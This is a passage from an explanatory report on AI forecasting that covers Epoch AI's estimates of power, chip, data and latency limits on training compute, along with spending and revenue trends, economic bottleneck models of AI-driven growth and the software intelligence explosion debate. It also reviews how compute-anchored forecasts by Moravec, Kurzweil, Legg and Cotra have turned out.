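Epoch AI left out synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write for other models to learn from, because the evidence was thin, but it did estimate the cost. If a developer trains a new model with ten times the compute of an existing one, the old model may be able to write text about as good as the new model's by reasoning step by step, which uses ten times as much computation on its output. Writing the whole training set this way would cost about as much as training the new model, so a shortage of human text would roughly double the cost of the run but not stop it.

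Developers have since avoided much of the shortage by using reinforcement learning. *AI in 2030* estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers to generate trillions of tokens of practice for its R1 model. This kind of training uses a lot of compute but very little new human-written text, so the formula above does not limit it. Epoch AI thought developers might exhaust public text before 2027, but did not expect this to halt growth.

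The substitute works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. For a business strategy or a long scientific project, nobody can grade millions of attempts, and a model that learns mostly from its own unchecked output may stop improving or get worse. So the data ceiling no longer limits how much compute developers can use, but it could still limit which skills models gain from that compute.

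### Latency

Latency limits a run because some steps have to wait for others. Training must update the model's parameters after each batch of text before starting on the next. Within each batch, the calculation must pass through the model's layers one after another, forward and then backward. Adding chips lets a developer use larger batches, but beyond a certain size, larger batches add little to what the model learns.

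Training a model with 700 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens, a batch size that GPT-4's developers may have used. If the run lasts nine months, each batch must finish in a tenth of a second. With a delay of about 120 microseconds per layer, the model can have some 850 layers, roughly what Epoch AI assumes for a model of that size. The run would use about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. After allowing for slower links between servers and for batches that grow with the model, Epoch AI estimated that latency limits training runs to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

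The distance between data centres matters little. On an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop joining data centres across the United States, the signal delay in sharing an update is about 0.11 seconds, which would allow a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP in 300 days. Bandwidth is a tighter limit. With one 2024 network switch at each site, an update would take five seconds and the largest run would be 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can lay more fibre and use many switches at once, and Epoch AI estimated that this would raise the limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2030, at a modest cost compared with that of the chips.

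### Which ceiling comes first

| Ceiling | Largest run in 2030, as estimated in 2024 | Width of range | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 2.0 OOMs | Known large sites suggest about 10²⁹ or less |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1.7 OOMs | Sales growth within the expected range, despite a memory shortage |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 3.5 OOMs | Reinforcement learning gets round it where answers are easy to check |
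| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP | 1.5 OOMs | Still far above any run under discussion |

Epoch AI concluded that power would probably be the first constraint to limit training runs, followed by chips, and that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely feasible. That order still looks right for 2030, although memory is the more pressing shortage until 2027. The 2 × 10²⁹ estimate now looks slightly optimistic, and Epoch AI's 2025 figure of 10²⁹ is half as large.

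A training run is feasible only if every constraint allows it, so the chance that it is feasible is lower than the chance that any single constraint allows it. Suppose power, chips and data each had an 80% chance of allowing a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the three were independent, the chance that all of them allowed it would be 51%. The combined chance is probably higher, because a boom in AI investment would expand power and chip supply together, and Epoch AI included that link in its model.

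The width of the ranges makes less difference to dates than it might seem, because training compute grows so quickly. The power range covers a factor of 100, which is less than three years of growth at fivefold a year. If that trend continues from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, training runs would reach the bottom of the range in late 2027 and the top in late 2030.

How much a ceiling on training runs delays AGI depends on how much compute AGI needs. A forecaster who thinks it needs 10³⁰ FLOP with 2025 algorithms expects developers to reach AGI in 2028 at recent growth rates, with a run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If runs could never exceed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the date would slip by less than six months. If AGI needed 10³⁴ FLOP, a permanent ceiling of 2 × 10²⁹ would move the date from 2032 to 2035. The delay would be longer if algorithmic progress depends on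 growing budgets.

### How long a run can last

Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing replaced that growth, training compute would grow about threefold a year instead of fivefold.

Developers have a good reason not to let a run drag on. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and wants the best model it can get by a certain date. If it waits, it can train with better algorithms but has fewer days left. When algorithms improve *g*-fold a year, and the company cannot switch methods halfway, the best length for the run is

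1 ÷ ln(*g*) years

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the longest training run worth doing is 11 months. If it improves sixfold, the limit is under 7 months. A company that starts a longer run will do worse than a rival that waits and starts later. Companies also want to release products and learn from them, which helps explain why runs last only about two months.

A developer short of power could get 5.5 times the compute from the same chips by extending a training run from two months to 11. This one-time gain equals a little more than one year of growth at the recent rate.

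### Construction times

Larger projects also take longer to start. In a 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI estimated how the delay between planning computing capacity and using it grows with the amount a company invests.

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
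| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time an expansion takes. These delays add up because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once when the returns are so uncertain. They would rather pay for a tenfold step and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing equipment, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the delays would push that to about 2035.

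Much of that five-year slip depends on how the delays combine. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would delay the date by only about two years. Epoch AI lets the delays accumulate, which fits investors who wait for each stage to pay off before starting the next. If they start earlier, most of the extra delay disappears.

So far, companies have evidently been willing to order the next site before the current one has proved worthwhile. The newsletter itself mentions that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Its forecast for Meta's Hyperion site was late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than Epoch AI expects now. But chip factories take longer than 122 days to build, so the newsletter's argument gets stronger as projects become large enough to require new ones.

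Construction times limit a company's total computing power more directly than they limit its largest training run. Epoch AI thought developers could keep expanding runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips.

### Spending and revenue

Companies have already reached the kind of spending that Lohn and Musser thought improbable, though not on a single model. According to the IEA, the largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and planned to invest 75% more in 2026, or at least $700 billion. That is about 2.2% of US GDP, which Gizmodo gives as $32.4 trillion. By Lohn and Musser's figures, the Apollo programme cost the same share of GDP in a year.

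Growth in spending may be slowing. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast of $1 trillion on data centres in 2026 and $2.1 trillion in 2028, a rise of about 45% a year. With world GDP at $120 trillion (Fortune, 2026), that spending would rise from 0.8% of world output to about 1.7%. *AI in 2030* estimates that the cluster for one leading run in 2030 would cost around $200 billion, less than the 1% of GDP at which Cotra's model caps spending on a run. These sums are possible, but the IEA notes that technology companies can no longer pay for data centres out of their own funds. They need lenders and shareholders, who could decide to stop funding them.

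Investors' confidence depends heavily on revenue, which has grown faster than almost anyone expected. In 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* identified no company that had grown from about $10 billion a year to $100 billion within three years, as OpenAI planned to. Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, then went from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion in seven months. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the two companies' combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Axios (2026) put it at $120 billion in late July. These totals are somewhat inflated, because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

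The companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. If it grew 3.6-fold a year from August 2026, it would reach $100 trillion, most of what the world now produces in a year, by the end of 2031. If it grew threefold a year, it would get there in late 2032. You and Bye call the extrapolation very naive, and there are signs that growth will fall below these rates much sooner. Revenue almost doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but took about four months to double again. Gizmodo cites a Reuters report that Anthropic projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which would mean its revenue less than doubling each year from its July level.

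This is the same kind of argument as Lohn and Musser's, and it has the same weakness. Revenue cannot keep tripling into the mid-2030s unless world output grows enormously, so one of the two trends must change. But that doesn't tell a forecaster whether AI revenue will level off at $300 billion or $30 trillion, which is most of what they want to know. World output is also not a fixed ceiling, since AI that earned $30 trillion a year would probably be raising it.

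## Do economic bottlenecks cap the change AI can bring?

Some forecasts are mainly about when the economy will reach certain milestones, such as machines doing most paid work or output growing many times faster than it does now. Developers could train a very capable model and still be far from these milestones, because AI would also have to improve the parts of the economy that change slowly. Economists call those parts bottlenecks and disagree about how much they limit the gains from improving everything else.

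### How a few slow tasks limit the whole

In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Economists use the accident to illustrate weak links, which are tasks that hold back all the others when they are done badly or are in short supply. Weak links also hold back ordinary economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

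In the 1960s William Baumol described how, when productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the slow industries take up a growing share of costs and increasingly set the pace of the whole economy. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. According to the summary of their result in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI that generated ideas in place of people could in principle make growth explode, but sectors that are hard to improve would keep it bounded.

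The usual formula for this is

Y = [Σ *aᵢ* × *xᵢ*ʳ]^(1/*r*)

Here Y is output, *xᵢ* is how much of task *i* the economy does compared with today, and *aᵢ* is that task's share of total costs today. *r* measures how well tasks can replace one another. They are perfect replacements when *r* = 1, and every task is essential when *r* is below zero.

Suppose that machines supply a share *s* of the tasks without limit, while the rest stay as they are. With *r* below zero, a huge *xᵢ* raised to the power *r* is almost zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the sum and leave 1 − *s*. Then

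largest possible output ÷ today's output = (1 − *s*)^(1/*r*)

At *r* = −1, an unlimited supply of half the tasks can at most double output. The limit is tenfold for 90% of tasks and a hundredfold for 99%. This case is Amdahl's law, with the time spent on each task adding up like the running times of a program's steps. Other values of *r* give very different ceilings.

| Share of tasks in unlimited supply | Ceiling at *r* = −2.33 | Ceiling at *r* = −1 | Ceiling at *r* = −0.43 | Ceiling at *r* = −0.2 |
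|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 5 times | 32 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 215 times | 100,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 46,000 times | 10 billion times |

These ceilings assume that nobody changes jobs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead assumes that people can move to the tasks that machines cannot do. The same workforce then covers only a share 1 − *s* of the tasks and does 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as much of each, which multiplies the ceiling by that factor. At *r* = −1, the ceilings rise from 2, 10 and 100 to 4, 100 and 10,000. The true ceilings probably lie somewhere in between, since a programmer who loses a job to AI cannot immediately become an electrician.

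### Estimating *r*

Economists estimate *r* indirectly, from the elasticity of substitution, σ, using *r* = 1 − 1/σ. The elasticity is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a review of many studies with a mean σ of 0.3 for capital and labour, and newer papers with values between 0.4 and 0.7. These values put *r* between about −2.3 and −0.4. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ between tasks must be lower than σ between capital and labour, because when machines get cheaper, firms also give them new tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. They use 0.3 for σ between tasks.

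Spending on computers provides a rough check on *r*. If *r* were zero, computers would earn a constant share of income however cheap they became, and if *r* were below zero, their share would shrink as they got cheaper. In the United States, their share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although chips now hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

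With these values, even extreme automation has modest effects. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If AI did all software work in unlimited quantity, GDP would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI doing all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. Output rises by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, but more than triples at σ = 0.75. They assume the displaced workers stay idle. If those workers doubled the labour available for the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48%.

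The main argument for a higher *r* is that firms adapt. Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), observes that estimates over longer periods tend to put *r* closer to zero. One possible reason, which Jones himself suggested in 2003, is that firms eventually invent production methods that make good use of whatever has become plentiful. The ceiling could therefore hold next year but be a poor guide to the next twenty years.

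### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), he estimated that AI could meaningfully affect about 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within ten years. Studies of generative AI tools had found average productivity gains of about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) over the decade. His first draft that year put the upper limit at 0.71%, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The gain in GDP is larger, 1.1% to 1.6% according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, because firms also buy more equipment.

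The multiplication rests on Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu (2025) explains in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* that the theorem holds as long as AI's effects come from cheaper or better work on individual tasks. The result is a ceiling if AI reaches no more than 4.6% of tasks in the decade, the savings stay near those of early tools, and AI does not speed up growth through new products or faster science. Acemoglu thought even this estimate might be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn.

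Acemoglu's estimate is low because he assumed that AI would affect a small share of tasks and save a modest amount on each, not because of bottlenecks. Both the share and the saving can change. If AI supplied 4.6% of tasks in unlimited quantity, output could rise by 4.8% at *r* = −1, about seven times his figure. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices in 2024 and, as Jones and Tonetti report, estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much as he did. Acemoglu's figures also describe early tools, which could complete only much shorter tasks than today's models can.

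So far, the measured effects have been closer to Acemoglu's view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. A gain that size across the whole economy would be about twice Acemoglu's ten-year figure, although the executives may have meant output per worker. His estimate describes the first years of generative AI fairly well, but it is a weak basis for a bound on the 2030s.

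### The case for explosive growth

Explosive growth usually means that world output grows by 30% or more a year, about ten times the present rate. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for it in 2023. Investment cannot quickly add human workers, so extra machines add less and less output. If AI can do people's work, investment can add workers as well as machines, and the higher output funds more of both. More AI researchers also produce more ideas, which raise output again. Erdil and Besiroglu considered explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted, partly because of possible physical bottlenecks.

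Estimates of the effect on research depend on *r* in the same way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a formula equivalent to *r* = 0 and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because about 70% of US spending on research and development goes to labour. A thousandfold rise in thinking then multiplies research effort by 1,000⁰·⁷, or about 126. With the same weight and *r* = −1, no amount of extra thinking could raise research effort more than 3.3-fold, because laboratories and equipment would limit it.

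Jones and Tonetti argue that bottlenecks can greatly slow an explosion in economic growth without preventing it. They used ChatGPT to estimate that the share of tasks performed by machines in the US private business sector rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened.

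In their accounts, the share of tasks left to people has fallen from 67% to 19% since 1950, or about 1.7% a year. At σ = 0.3, with workers moving to the remaining tasks, that raises the ceiling by about 2.5% a year, close to the 2.3% a year by which labour became more productive. To raise the ceiling by 30% a year, as explosive growth would require, machines would have to cut the remaining share by about 17% a year, ten times as fast as before, taking it from 19% to 3% within a decade.

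Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Real incomes can't be infinite, so the model stops being usable at that point.

Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, whereas if machines can do everything, growth explodes. The hard tasks include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that the historical data don't settle which future is right. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are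 gone, although he considers an acceleration distinctly possible.

Critics mostly accept the formula and dispute the pace of automation. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites a version of the paper in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones allows. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a model by Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues also includes bottlenecks but can produce an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

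The ceiling set by economic bottlenecks narrows forecasts over short periods in which the set of automated tasks hardly changes. Over several decades, the ceiling depends mainly on which tasks AI learns to do and how soon, so it narrows forecasts much less. Most of the disagreement about 2040 is therefore about AI's abilities and their spread through the economy.

### The same ceiling inside AI research

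AI research also combines inputs that may not substitute for one another. Researchers think of ideas and then test them in experiments that use a lot of computing power. If AI systems did the thinking, their number could grow enormously as algorithms improved, while the number of chips stayed nearly fixed. This could lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because better AI produces better algorithms without new hardware. The need for computing power to run experiments may or may not hold this back.

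Davidson's version of the formula gives thinking and compute equal weight and holds compute fixed. At *r* = −1, unlimited thinking makes algorithms improve at most twice as fast as today. At *r* = −0.4 the limit is about 6 times, and at *r* = −0.2 about 30 times. Epoch AI had argued that at −0.4, an estimate from US manufacturing, a software explosion would end after less than a tenfold improvement.

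How fast AI could change depends heavily on these limits. If algorithms now improve threefold a year, four orders of magnitude of improvement take about eight years. At the maximum speeds for *r* = −1, −0.4 and −0.2, they would take about four years, a year and a half, and three months respectively, or longer if new ideas become harder to find.

Davidson thinks that *r* for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and gives several reasons:

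- Economists estimated *r* from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
- Their estimates cover more workers, but not smarter or faster ones.
- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the number of experiments can grow on the same chips.
- The number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs has fallen over the past ten years, because those runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

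He also thinks a top speed below 10 times today's is implausible, after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. This is a judgement about an untested situation, like the judgements behind the floors on solar prices, but in the opposite direction.

A commenter on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objected that the formula assumes today's mix of researchers and compute is balanced. If the world had the same chips but only one slow researcher, the commenter argued, the same calculation would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could barely outpace that one. In a reply on LessWrong, Davidson accepted a related objection, that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. He thought this objection was weaker if the scarce input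 is near-frontier experiments rather than compute in general.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. If companies buy much more compute per employee when it becomes cheap relative to wages, compute is a good substitute for researchers. The result depends on how compute is measured. For raw compute, σ was 2.58, which implies no ceiling. For experiments near the size of the companies' own training runs, σ was indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because chips became cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

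Whitfill and Wu's study has only 27 data points. They also assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, and they note that both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could improve the data by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but they call this expensive.

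Two studies from autumn 2026 examine whether an acceleration would sustain itself. Tadepalli shows that this requires fast enough improvement in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Using METR's time horizons and task lengths, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that previously only people could do. The ceiling then rises about 11-fold for each doubling of cumulative research, far more than the twofold needed. It would rise less if horizons on real work are growing more slowly than METR's, as Naam found.

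The efficiency condition is met more narrowly. Each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain needed, and published estimates of the rate of efficiency gains differ by a factor of ten. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so its results don't resolve Whitfill and Wu's question.

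Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that an acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that one of its models made them four times as productive, or about 9% per point over the 16 points gained since early 2025. The engineers probably overestimated, which would put the true gain further below the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

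Neither study finds a ceiling low enough to rule out a fast acceleration, and neither finds strong enough evidence to expect one. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that, despite bottlenecks, AI will raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware. That is about five years of progress at the recent rate of 10.7-fold a year. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a different measure and estimates about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten.

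### How fast people adopt AI

AI may take years to take over even work that it can do well. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would spread through the economy like earlier general technologies. They distinguish between inventing a method, building a useful product and getting people to use it, and think the last step is limited by how fast people and organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and working routines around it. In medicine and other risky fields, regulators and users also want evidence before they trust a machine, and some of that evidence takes years to collect.

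One reply is that AI companies don't have to wait for anyone else. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a stronger version, in which robotics might lag and regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law, but automated engineers would then solve the remaining problems themselves.

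Revenue also suggests that adoption can be quick. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. It is still less than a thousandth of world output, although users probably get much more value from AI than they pay for it.

The reply is weakest where the obstacle is political or physical. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They also think that an acceleration could stay narrow, with AI improving rapidly at work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, while other work changes slowly. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that bottlenecks aren't clearly strong enough to stop AI research from speeding up, but that nobody has worked out how long even very capable AI would need to build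 most of the physical technologies expected from it. One exception is Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in size within weeks.

Slow adoption mostly delays AI's effects rather than capping them. A forecaster who believes Narayanan and Kapoor can still expect AI to match people at most cognitive work soon, with the economic transformation coming decades later. Slow output growth also doesn't imply that AI is harmless. Jones notes that weak links could speed up the risks while slowing the benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system's software or a virology laboratory's security.

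## How did earlier forecasts based on compute anchors turn out?

Forecasters who tied the arrival of AI to the growth of computing were right that compute would drive progress, but most misjudged how fast compute would grow. Around 2000, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg gave dates between the late 2020s and 2040. Cotra and Davidson built much more careful models in the 2020s and got dates in the 2040s and 2050s, mainly because they expected algorithms to improve slowly.

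### Hardware that matches a brain

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, the roboticist Moravec (2004) describes how his estimates changed over thirty years. In the early 1970s, he compared switching operations in brains and computers and concluded that a brain performs about 10¹² operations a second. The computers AI researchers used at the time were a million times slower. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought those computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

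In the mid-1980s Moravec started from the retina instead. A computer needs about 10⁹ operations a second to detect edges and motion as well as a retina does, and scaling up by the number of neurons gives 10¹³ for the whole brain. In the 1990s he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain are larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. Despite the higher estimate, he still expected an affordable computer to match the brain around 2030, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

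*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project, lists Moravec as having predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040. His own writing clearly supports only the second date. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. These dates are for hardware, but the book also has the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. Readers disagree about whether that phrase refers to intelligence or only to computing power. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec forecast a mobile machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

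Moravec's hardware forecasts have done well. By 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, into a machine that performed over 10¹³ operations a second. In 2023 an H100 cost $30,000 and supplied about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000, a third of Moravec's later target for 2030. But nobody turned the supercomputers of 2004 into humanlike machines. Moravec also expected that by 2010 robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. People could buy robot vacuum cleaners by then, but not robots like the ones he described.

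The inventor Ray Kurzweil also extrapolated the price of computing. By his own account in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent statements, he used a price chart in 1999 to predict human-level computers by 2029. He repeated the date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ computations a second by the early 2030s. If the H100's figure improves 1.5-fold a year, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁵ in 2032, a hundredth of what he expected. His date could still turn out right, because developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run and don't have to wait for a $1,000 machine.

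Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, concluded around 2001, after reading Kurzweil, that exponential growth in computing power and data would give researchers a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use both. He explained in Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023) that he expected researchers in the 2020s to be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. In 2011 Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, and in 2023 he still gave 50% by 2028.

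In 2011, Legg also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, one network that handles text, images, games and robot actions, came close in 2022, more than two years late.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* concludes that anchoring on the brain has a "surprisingly good track record", because these three predictions look better now than what most of the forecasters' contemporaries would probably have said. It leaves out I. J. Good, who in 1970 used the size of the brain to predict an intelligent machine by 2003 at the latest. The people who chose the three predictions also expect AGI soon, so the selection favours early dates.

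### How Cotra forecast the supply of compute

Cotra estimated how much effective compute one developer could use for a training run in each future year. She combined three inputs:

- **Spending.** The largest run would cost about $20 million at the end of 2020 and $1 billion in 2025. After that the cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of GDP, and then grow with the economy at about 3% a year.
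- **The price of compute.** A dollar would buy about 1.3 times as much each year.
- **Algorithms.** The compute needed for a given result would fall about 1.3-fold a year.

Cotra's combined estimate of the compute required had a median near 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, 12 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's training compute. The table's hand calculation applies the inputs to that median alone, whereas Cotra used a full probability distribution.

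| Period | Spending, per year | Compute per dollar, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | OOMs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025 | 2.2× | 1.3× | 1.3× | 3.7× | 2.8 |
| 2025 to 2042 | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.3× | 2.4× | 6.4 |
| 2042 to 2053 | 1.03× | 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2.7 |

The rough calculation gives 2053, close to the median of about 2050 usually cited from Cotra's report. More than half of the wait comes after 2035, when Cotra expected spending growth to be slow or about to slow.

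In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 60% by 2050. None of her roughly five reasons was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

### What happened to the inputs

In 2022, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted several of the same quantities. The table compares their predictions with Cotra's and with later measurements.

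| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Tournament forecasters, 2022 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run by 2025 | $1 billion | $70 million at the high end | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2 years after 2025 | 6 years or more, even at the fast end | About 9 months in recent years |
| Growth in compute per dollar | 1.3-fold a year | Slower over the long run | 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year |
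| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | Shorter than Cotra's | About 8 months |

Cotra overestimated the cost of a training run in 2025 by a factor of two or three, but her forecast of its growth was close. She expected the cost to rise fiftyfold in five years, but it rose almost ninetyfold, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3. Runs also became longer, which added to the growth in compute, and she did not model this.

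The tournament forecasters did much worse on spending. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train in 2022, more than their median forecast for the largest run of 2024. Combining their inputs with Cotra's compute requirement would move the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090. They answered before ChatGPT's release, but three years after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. They were closer than Cotra on algorithmic progress, although their question covered only image classification.

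Cotra warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source, a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. The compute required had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3, reasoning that researchers can improve a narrow benchmark directly but have no such target for transformative AI. Transformative AI might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

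Both reasons were sensible, but they moved the estimate in the wrong direction. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that measured progress differs tenfold between easy and hard targets. By 2019 researchers had already found most of the large savings on AlexNet's task, but much more remained to be found at the frontier. In the hand calculation, keeping the unadjusted 1.7-fold rate moves the date from 2053 to about 2042.

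### Two recalculations

Raw training compute grew about 4.4-fold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, effective compute grew about 13-fold a year, or 5.6 orders of magnitude over the whole period. Cotra's inputs allowed for half that growth, 2.8 orders of magnitude, by 2025.

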